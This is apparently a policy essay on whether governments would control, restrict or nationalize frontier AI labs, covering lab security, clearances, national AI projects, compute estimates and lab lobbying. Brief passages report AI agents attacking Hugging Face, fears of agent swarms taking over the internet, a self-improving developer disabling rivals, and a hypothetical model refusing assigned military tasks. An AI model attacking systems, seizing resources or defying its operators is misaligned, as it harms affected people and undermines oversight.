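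A coding assistant that can read a lab's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another, so a lab with strict compartments would have to restrict its AI agents as well as its people. Agents that could each read only part of the research might be less useful. The fourth level bans coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, but a frontier lab could comply by running its own model locally.

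Labs have already adopted milder versions of these requirements. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI staff who worked on a new model could discuss it only with colleagues admitted to the project. OpenAI later sold that model to the public.

### Foreign researchers and clearances

Security rules also affect whom a lab can employ. The America First Policy Institute says its research found that over half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and that "perhaps as much as 50%" of all their researchers are unvetted Chinese nationals. If only slightly more than half are foreign, the second figure would mean that these companies employ almost no Indian, Canadian or European researchers. The 50% figure is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

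The best-known independent figures classify researchers by where they took their first degree, not by current nationality. AI Frontiers cites data from MacroPolo, a think tank, in which nearly half of the world's top AI researchers came from China by this measure. Among top researchers at American institutions in 2022, the share was about 38%. These figures include people at universities and people who have since become American citizens, so the share of Chinese nationals at the labs could be well below 50%. It is still probably large enough that excluding them would seriously damage American research.

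The harm to a lab from requiring security clearances would depend on how many jobs needed one. Normally only American citizens can get a clearance, so the requirement would exclude even permanent residents, whom export law treats like Americans. If only the 30 people with direct access to the weights needed clearances, a lab could probably fill those jobs with citizens. If all 1,000 of its researchers needed them and half were not citizens, it would lose 500 researchers. Checks on the rest could take months or years, and a lab with a four-month lead could lose it in that time.

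Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would cover only small groups because most lab work doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights. This argument is persuasive for weights but less so for methods, which far more people need to know. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, warned that top engineers would join a start-up if told to live in rural North Dakota.

Researchers who lost their jobs might also take what they knew to a rival. In 1950 American officials revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, over suspected communist ties. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

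A citizenship test would also miss some spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that Chinese intelligence recruits American citizens with family or financial ties to China. Checks on individual behaviour and a requirement that two people approve any sensitive action apply to everyone, regardless of citizenship. The National Security Agency adopted such measures after Edward Snowden, one of its contractors, leaked its secrets in 2013.

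In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These accounts relied largely on unnamed sources and described official advice and company practice, not a published law. DeepSeek has nevertheless continued to release open-weight models, which anyone can download.

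### The Gladstone study and the presidential memorandum

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, an American firm that studies AI and national security. They spent 12 months working out how the United States could secure a national project to build superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers, and toured data centres with former special forces operators to look for weaknesses.

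They concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. They also found that American data centres depend on Chinese components that a spy could tamper with, and that moving the supply chain home would take years. A secure project would therefore need a new data centre with protection designed in from the start, and construction might have to start within months.

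Many of their sources are anonymous, and the public version is partly redacted, so readers can't check the strongest claims. The interviews are better evidence of what insiders feared than of how much China had stolen. One former OpenAI researcher disputed the authors' view that lab executives underestimate spying. He guessed that executives understand the danger but expect little punishment for bad security and don't want to fall behind competitors. If he is right, better information won't persuade the labs to spend more on security, but a mandate that binds all of them might.

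Harris and Harris want an economic "offramp" that would release useful capabilities without compromising security, so that ordinary Americans eventually benefit. The public would get access after the secure project had succeeded, whereas labs now depend on public sales while they build the next model.

The Trump administration has taken a much lighter approach. On June 5, 2026, the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which mainly directs how national security agencies use AI. NSPM-12 followed a week later and covers the security of the government's own sensitive computer systems. The America First Policy Institute quotes the memorandums as telling agencies to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI from foreign theft and interference. The word "willing" means that labs can decline. A lab that accepts could get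 warnings about spies and help with its defences while still selling its newest model.

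## A Manhattan Project for AI, and lesser forms of state control

Harris and Harris worked out how to secure a national superintelligence project, though nobody has started one. People who want one often compare it to the Manhattan Project, but they use the comparison for at least four different proposals.

| Proposal | What the government would do | Must it be secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Public money for a race | Pay companies to build advanced AI faster | No |
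| Pooled computing power | Bring several companies' chips into one programme | No |
| Merged labs | Combine the labs' staff and models in one organisation | No |
| Classified programme | Direct the research in secure sites with cleared staff | Yes |

A government can pay for research and let companies sell the results, as it does with many medicines. Pooling chips or merging labs would make secrecy easier to impose, since officials would have only one organisation to control. But that organisation could still sell its models.

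In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) quotes the program's purpose as "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence capability". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The commission proposed public money for this race, through multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and top priority for their supplies. Despite the program's name, a company could accept both and keep selling its newest model.

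### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025 and the Energy Department runs. People have compared it to the Manhattan Project from the start, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, but its purpose is quite different. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a "scientific platform" that gives researchers AI models, supercomputers and data for work on subjects such as fusion energy. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development, and Genesis aims to double what the country gets for that money within a decade.

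MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission received more than 5,000 proposals in its first year and started 297 projects across all 50 states. National laboratories, universities and companies apply together in teams. They typically keep ownership of their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. Some projects concern national security and may involve classified work, but the programme as a whole depends on outsiders taking part. About 70 organisations belonged to its consortium in November 2026, up from 40 in July.

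Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, though a Senate draft from November offers about $468 million for work related to Genesis. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that "we're limited" by funding. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that he has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

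At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP. Berg and Ho estimate that the same share would be about $122 billion a year today. The Senate's figure is less than 0.5% of that amount. Genesis is best described as public money for science, with some donated computing power. The companies that contribute models still sell them to everyone else.

### What pooled computing power would buy

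Writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent as heavily as it did on the Moon landings. They did not recommend or predict such a project, and did not specify how secret it would be.

They measure a training run by its total number of arithmetical operations:

money spent on chips × speed per dollar × length of the run × share of that speed actually used = size of the training run

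The Apollo programme cost 0.8% of US GDP at its peak, a share equal to about $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% of the money going on hardware and each dollar buying 30% more computing speed than the year before. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations.

As a check, Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and added up the chips that would be in the United States anyway. These came to the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations. Their headline estimate, which lies between the two results, is that a national project could complete a run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and 500 times the largest completed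 by mid-2025.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Berg and Ho thought this was manageable, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Building enough capacity for the project might cost $8 billion, a small part of the budget, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of the queue.

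Epoch AI had earlier studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold each year and so reach this scale around 2030. A national project would therefore reach it about two years sooner. Roughly half of that gain comes from pooling chips, because one organisation with everyone's chips would have four to five times as many as the largest single developer, which is about a year of growth at the usual rate.

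Several things could slow the project. A war over Taiwan might persuade Washington to start it, but would also cut off the supply of chips. Labs also have to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and extra money can't shorten all of them. Buying so many chips at once would raise their price.

Companies' plans in 2026 make the spending assumption look much less extreme. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Spread evenly, that is $52 billion a year, or two-fifths of the Manhattan Project's peak. Five companies with commitments of that size would outspend Berg and Ho's national project. OpenAI plans 10 gigawatts of capacity and $500 billion of investment for its Stargate programme, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman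 advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). That is more power than the national project would need, though OpenAI will spread it over several sites and use much of it to serve customers.

Private investors are already supplying much of the money that a national project was supposed to provide. The government could still put the chips under one organisation, but this is the part the companies have most reason to resist. A training run that used most of the country's AI chips for 100 days would leave few to answer customers' requests, so the public could lose access to good models for a while even if nothing about the project was secret.

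### Control without ownership

A state can also gain control of the labs step by step, without buying them, which is usually called soft nationalization. Officials add contracts, rules and orders as their security worries grow, and it gradually becomes harder to tell whether they are regulating a lab or running it. They might start by requiring labs to report large training runs. Later they could station liaison officers inside the labs, approve important customers, license the largest training runs or take seats on the board. At the extreme, a single government agency would decide who could use any advanced model.

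By late 2026 the US government had tried some of the milder steps, including lists of approved customers for two labs' models in June. Most such steps have little effect on what the public can use. A liaison officer, for example, learns a lab's secrets but doesn't stop it from selling anything. Control over customers does limit public access, and the government can exercise it without owning any part of a lab.

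Outright ownership seems unlikely, partly because the government has no need to run a company if it can get what it wants by sending a letter. Many American policymakers also believe that competition between private firms gave the country its lead. At Google and Meta, the AI labs are so closely tied to the rest of the business that the state would struggle to separate them.

The price is another obstacle. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic hopes to sell shares to the public at a valuation near $2 trillion. Buying both at those prices would cost $3.4 trillion, about 14 years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak level. Seizing the companies wouldn't avoid this cost, because the Fifth Amendment would entitle their owners to compensation.

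Nationalizing the AI labs would become much cheaper if they ran out of money. The government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 because they were failing, and an AI lab with huge commitments to buy computing power could get into similar trouble. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) recommends public ownership in that case. It argues on economic grounds and complains that the labs gave up their early promises to serve the public and became ordinary corporations guarding their investors' value. A government that took over the labs to make them serve the public would have little reason to keep their models secret.

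Trump has considered the smaller step of taking government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. When TIME asked whether the government might do this, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the chip maker Intel, in which the government bought about 9.9% of the shares in 2025 for $8.9 billion without getting a board seat. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5%, while a source said in July that Anthropic had held no such talks. Such a stake would give the government no direct power over releases, and it would give the Treasury a financial interest in the labs' sales, which secrecy would reduce.

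### Altman's three endings

In mid-October 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three ways the industry thought the development of advanced AI might end, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*.

1. Countries set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. It enforces safety standards on the labs.
2. The main labs merge, or work under a single organisation that supplies models to its member countries. Altman called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had imagined an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory.
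3. One developer builds AI that improves itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its wealth to deny everyone else computing power, or to "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Altman reportedly prefers international inspection. OpenAI had publicly proposed an international inspection agency in May 2023, with powers to audit systems and track the use of computing power and energy, according to Inc. Russia. He said of a takeover by one company, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, and added that he had included it only for completeness. Some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has connections there. Altman said OpenAI would decide within a year which path to support.

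Each of these plans would affect secrecy, though none is an American government project. Inspectors would learn a great deal about the labs and might have to keep most of it confidential, as nuclear inspectors do. An organisation that supplied its member countries could refuse to supply other countries. In Altman's third ending, the winning company could keep its best model to itself without any government asking it to.

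International inspection and a merger would both require rivals to cooperate, and Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind its competitors. A lab that won't slow down alone has reason to want the state to restrain every lab, but just as much reason to keep racing until that happens.

### Whether a state could run an automated lab

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that nationalization would work. In June 2026, when the export order against Anthropic was the day's news, he listed the constraints on the US government in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. One was that it "cannot nationalize these companies and then proceed to run them effectively". He gave no reason there, but according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he had argued in March that private companies built the strongest models and that governments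 have a poor record with advanced software.

A more detailed case comes from jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by someone who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab. It traces what might happen if the government forced an unwilling lab to retrain its model for military use:

1. Staff deliver the new model but stop working late and become more cautious, so the work takes twice as long as usual.
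2. Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. They are already rich, and California's law lets them join a competitor immediately.
3. The lab reorganises to replace them, which slows projects that have nothing to do with the government.
4. Investors notice the political risk, and the lab struggles to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.
5. The government rescues it in return for board seats, more oversight and classified work. Clearance rules then divide the staff.
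6. Customers and more employees leave, and the state ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind.

The scenario is fictional, but it shows why a lab is harder to seize than a steel mill. Much of what its researchers know about training a good model isn't written down. Meta paid some researchers tens of millions of dollars to leave its competitors, and jhallard thought it still hadn't caught up with those companies. A government would find it even harder to assemble a working team by force.

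Automated research might remove this obstacle, since AI systems can't resign. The essay accepts this point, which it credits to Herbie Bradley. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers "breaks when you squeeze it", but one in which 15 executives supervise AI systems looks more like a defence contractor, which the government knows how to manage. On this view, the government could wait until the labs no longer needed most of their staff, an approach the essay calls "nationalization by patience".

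Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that stage in 2026, by their own measurements. A government that took over either lab but lost its researchers would have lacked the people who chose the experiments and noticed when the agents went wrong.

Further automation helps the state only if the state can replace the people who remain. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and AI takes over 95% of their work, so that 50 people could do the rest. If any 50 of them would do, the lab could carry on after 950 walked out. If only 50 particular people have the necessary judgement, losing ten of them would remove a fifth of the human work that everything else depends on. Those 50 would have more bargaining power than any 50 researchers have today. Jhallard thinks nobody yet knows which case is more likely.

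The state would also need more than researchers. It could readily buy or requisition chips and electricity, which matter more as AI supplies the labour. But labs also learn from millions of users where a model fails, and they use that information to train the next one. A classified lab would lose most of this information, and automated researchers could only partly replace it by testing models on tasks they made up themselves. Officials might also choose poor goals for the research, even if the AI carrying it out were very capable.

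The AI itself might not cooperate. In jhallard's scenario, the model refuses some military tasks because of how it was trained. The government would then need engineers willing to retrain it, or other AI systems able to do the job.

The reply to Cowen is therefore reasonable as a prediction about a fully automated lab but wrong about the labs of 2026. A government that fears losing a race will see a risk in waiting and want to act early, while the staff can still leave. Forecasts of full automation range from 2028 to 2032, so waiting for it could take two to six years.

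Automation would also make secrecy easier, because a lab with 50 people supervising AI systems would need far fewer security clearances than one with 1,000 researchers.

### The case against a secret project

A secret American AI project might provoke China. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would try to stop the United States from building a decisive advantage. It could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, attack the data centres. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought a project large enough to matter would be hard to hide.

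Supporters can answer that China would feel just as threatened by a private American lab close to building superintelligence, and that a government could defend a data centre better than a company could. Both points have some merit, but official secrecy would make it harder for Beijing to tell a cautious research programme from a bid for dominance. When American physicists stopped publishing on fission, the Soviet Union inferred that the United States was working on a bomb.

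Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept the need for a large national programme but want to model it on Apollo, which was civilian and public. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They would spend public money on AI education, energy, safety research and applications such as health care, and on technical approaches that companies neglect. They expect a contest over power plants and data centres to suit China, which builds both quickly. They think AI knowledge has spread too far for anyone to contain it.

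Chessen and Martell worry mainly that people would distrust secret, military AI as many distrust nuclear power, and that this would slow AI's adoption. By their count, nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet many people fear it, partly because they associate it with the bomb. The comparison is suggestive, but accidents such as those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did much to turn people against nuclear power.

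A single project would also concentrate power. In 2024 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considered whether the West should have only one AGI project and leaned against it, mainly because several competing projects can keep each other in check. Automated research increases the danger because a project staffed mostly by AI would have few employees who could walk out. Such employees make it harder for a state to run a lab well, but they also protect against a state that wants to misuse it.

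People who favour state control reply that power is already concentrated in the hands of a few company bosses. Aschenbrenner would rather trust a government with courts, elections and a chain of command than a private chief executive. The journalist Spencer Ackerman reaches a similar conclusion from the left, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs".

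This is a better argument for public ownership than for secrecy. Courts and voters can restrain a government project only if they know what it is doing. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid the project from almost all of Congress. An equally secret AI project would have the powers of a state without most of the checks that are supposed to make a state safer than a company.

### Forecasts of nationalization

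Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different things. Aschenbrenner forecast a government project by 2027 or 2028, and a close partnership with private labs might be enough to count. Altman was talking about a government takeover of companies when he said in early 2026 that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism reported. He also has an obvious interest in reassuring investors. Around the same time, Kevin Roose, a host of the podcast *Hard Fork*, worried that the country was living through "an early dress rehearsal" for nationalization.

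Shortly after the export order in June, Cowen made the more specific prediction that the government would probably strengthen some of its own systems, take a few precautions and then allow Mythos to return, perhaps with extra safeguards. That is roughly what happened. Cowen also expected similar disputes from time to time, each of which would weaken both the companies and the government. The restriction on GPT-5.6 followed later in June.

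## What the labs have asked governments to do

The companies that a government might control or nationalize have also asked it for protection from spies and foreign rivals, defence contracts, freedom from rules, and more recently limits on what anyone may release or build. They usually cite national security. One company often makes several of these requests at once, though they have very different effects on secrecy. No lab is publicly known to have asked the government to classify a model it sells.

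### Protection from spies and rivals

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic's submission asked for channels for intelligence agencies to warn labs about spies, faster security clearances for lab staff, new security standards and tighter limits on chip exports. In a public talk that March, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that some industry secrets were a few lines of code worth $100 million, and that spies might already be stealing them.

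Dario Amodei's argument for chip controls starts from falling costs. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from February 2025, he estimated that a model of a given quality gets about four times cheaper to produce each year. Labs still spend more each year because they use the savings to train better models. On this view, DeepSeek's cheap model was not very surprising, and a Chinese lab would still need many chips to match the best American labs.

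Amodei repeated these requests in September 2026. He backed restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Most of what the labs have asked for would make weights and methods more secret without taking a model away from the public. The exceptions are the strictest security standards and any measures against distillation that require a lab to know who its customers are. Clearances also prevent employees from publicly discussing threats they learn about in classified briefings.

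### Defence contracts

In its submission to the Action Plan, OpenAI asked the government to develop custom models with the labs. The labs would train them on classified data for work that has no commercial market, such as some nuclear tasks. By July 2025 the Defense Department had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Some companies had changed their rules before taking on such work. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025.

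Under such contracts, labs provide secret models and keep their public ones available. But officials can threaten to cancel the contracts, as they did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms.

### Freedom to compete with China

In 2025, OpenAI mainly asked for less regulation. It wanted federal policy to override state AI laws and to protect the use of copyrighted material in training, and it warned that China would otherwise gain an advantage. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks, and that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule unfairly burdened American cloud companies. Both companies wanted to sell more AI to more people, which gave them a reason to oppose secrecy.

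In June 2026, when the White House was choosing OpenAI's customers for GPT-5.6, Dean Ball argued that labs recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026). If that period lasts four months, the 13 days that most customers waited for GPT-5.6 used up about a tenth of it. Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only the hundred or so companies that the government approves.

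Meta and Nvidia have gone further and defended open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive, and would only deprive American start-ups and universities of them. His argument depends on lab security staying poor. If labs learned to protect their weights, publishing them would give a rival models it couldn't otherwise get.

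By July 2025 Zuckerberg had become more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published. Nvidia has supported open models more consistently. It releases its own, and everyone who runs one needs chips, which Nvidia sells. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that the dire outlook for AI was "not grounded on science", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

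The rivalry with China can also be an argument for restriction. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejected the idea that the aim should be to spread the American technology stack around the world. He compared AI's strategic importance to that of nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so". He wants democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, which would leave American and allied customers with full access. But an official who accepted the comparison might want to restrict more than chips.

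### Power to block a model

Anthropic has changed its position more than once. In 2025 it supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or withdraw a model whose risks were unacceptable.

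According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal covers companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, and tell the regulator about serious incidents within 15 days. The public would not have access to a blocked model, but would know much more about the risks than it does under the government's present review.

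By September Amodei wanted to slow development as well as control releases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that labs give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that labs in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He had thought calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

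In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete pause, but he now wanted the law to cover models before they went on sale. Under his proposal, labs would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it and again when staff began using it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If the risks were unacceptable, or if safety and security fell short of the standard for a model that capable, the authorities could stop training and internal use as well as release.

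A lab would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety and security research.

These rules would have opposite effects on the gap between the models a lab uses internally and those the public can use. Suppose a lab finished a much stronger model on January 1. Under the waiting period, it couldn't use the model to build a successor until March or April, but it could sell the model in the meantime if the tests went well, so the public might benefit from the model before the lab's own research did. A power to block only public releases would let the lab keep using a model that nobody else could have.

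Elon Musk supported Amodei's September essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

OpenAI's position has moved back and forth. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

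OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has decided to publish its own progress on this measure despite the commercial sensitivity, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. If the figures include unreleased models, outsiders will be able to see roughly how far OpenAI's internal models are ahead of its released ones.

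### The employees' letter

Staff at the labs called for a slower pace before most of their bosses did. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It warned about AI systems that build their successors without human involvement, according to an opinion article in Townhall by Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute. Amodei's September essay borrowed the letter's title.

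Employees who own shares in a lab stand to lose money if it slows down, so the letter is somewhat better evidence of sincere worry than a statement from a company's policy team. The letter also depended on staff being free to speak. Security clearances and strict rules on what researchers may discuss would make a similar letter harder to write, even if the rules were meant only to stop spies.

### A standards body run by the labs

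On September 15 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had made a similar proposal in July. The model is FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs first wanted federal oversight but then planned to run their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA has legal authority over its member brokerages and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without similar backing, the new body would have little power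 over a lab that ignored it.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals may break it by agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption to let labs coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Cohere, a smaller AI company, alleged a cartel.

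Shared tests wouldn't require secrecy. But if the three labs agreed to delay their best models, the public would have to wait as it would under a government order, and no official would have to justify the delay.

Zuckerberg argued that labs already had good reasons to move at a safe pace without coordinating. According to Townhall, he also wanted companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards self-improving AI, and Meta has pledged to do so. Thayer wants every lab to commit at least 75% of its computing power to this, while one estimate puts the current share below 40%. Such a commitment would discourage a large gap between labs' internal and public models, though a lab could still serve customers an older model. It would also be less of a burden for Meta than for most labs, since Meta already has billions of users to serve.

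### Whether alarm invites state control

David Sacks accuses the labs of bringing state control on themselves. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks warned against nationalization. But Sacks also wrote that he could see why the proposal appealed even to many on the right. According to Gizmodo, he said Altman and Amodei had begun to retreat from their claims of massive job losses, "but the damage to public trust is done".

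Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, made a similar complaint. Fortune (2026) reports that he had been telling technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". He blamed companies that boasted of using AI to dismiss workers.

Fear of unemployment may lead to taxes or public ownership, but neither requires a government to hide a model. Sacks complained that Amodei had presented Mythos to officials as a cyber weapon. That description matters more for secrecy, because it gives officials a reason to restrict who can use the model.

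Amodei responds to the general charge by saying that people worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real". He considers it his duty to be open about those risks, and cites Mythos as proof that AI models now matter to national security. Even Sacks partly accepted the warning about Mythos. Officials also needed to know about the model to protect government systems. They would probably have reacted much more harshly if Anthropic had played down the model's abilities and they had learned of them from an attack.

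Events in June also suggest that calmer language would not have kept the government away. OpenAI spoke much more mildly about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the White House still asked it to limit the release. Officials said they acted against Fable 5 because of Amazon's finding, not because of anything Amodei had said in April.

Sacks has a better case about the choice of words. A lab can report exactly what a model did in a test without comparing it to a weapon. Comparisons with nuclear weapons make a nuclear-style response seem natural, even when the person making them wants something milder. The White House was considering a formal role in vetting models within weeks of Amodei's warning, but officials learned what Mythos could do at about the same time as they heard him describe it, so the timing doesn't show which mattered more.

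### Who would benefit

Every company in this debate has asked for something that would help its business.

| Company | What it has asked for | How it could gain | Evidence of other motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Blocking powers, a slower pace, chip controls | Restraints on rivals, especially Chinese ones | Delayed its next training run by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | Fewer state laws, later national rules | One set of rules to follow | Paused training and evaluation of its best models in September |
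| Google | Lighter export rules, later a standards body | More cloud sales, a say in the standards | Its leaders backed a slower pace, but it kept releasing models |
| Meta | Open models, no coordinated slowdown | Free models undercut rivals that sell access | Gives away models that are expensive to train |
| xAI | A slower pace | Time to catch up | Limits would bind it too |
| Nvidia | Open models, chip exports | More chip sales | Little that is visible |

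Anthropic draws the most suspicion because it has asked for the most. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had already filed draft papers for a share sale when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and that xAI, whose owner supported him, had raised $20 billion to expand. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that Amodei's essay was marketing for the share sale, but prefers to take him at his word. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, well below the roughly $2 trillion it had hoped for.

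A lab may impress investors by saying its product is dangerously powerful, but a promise to build the next one more slowly is harder to explain as marketing. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, so a lab that waits alone risks falling behind. OpenAI said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures that let outsiders check how much it lost.

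According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that regulating labs with large legal teams lets those labs write the rules and keep others out. The thresholds in Anthropic's June proposal partly address this objection, since they exempt a new company until it is spending or earning a great deal. The rules would be harder on a mid-sized lab that had just crossed those thresholds. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says much about controlling AI but little about controlling the officials who could switch it off, which is harder to answer.

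### What lobbying has changed

The best evidence that a company changed policy is the administration's agreement in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, days after Huang met Trump. But officials linked the decision to a trade deal over rare earth minerals, so the meeting may not have been decisive. The labs also proposed changes to a draft of the government's review framework, but outsiders can't tell which ones officials accepted.

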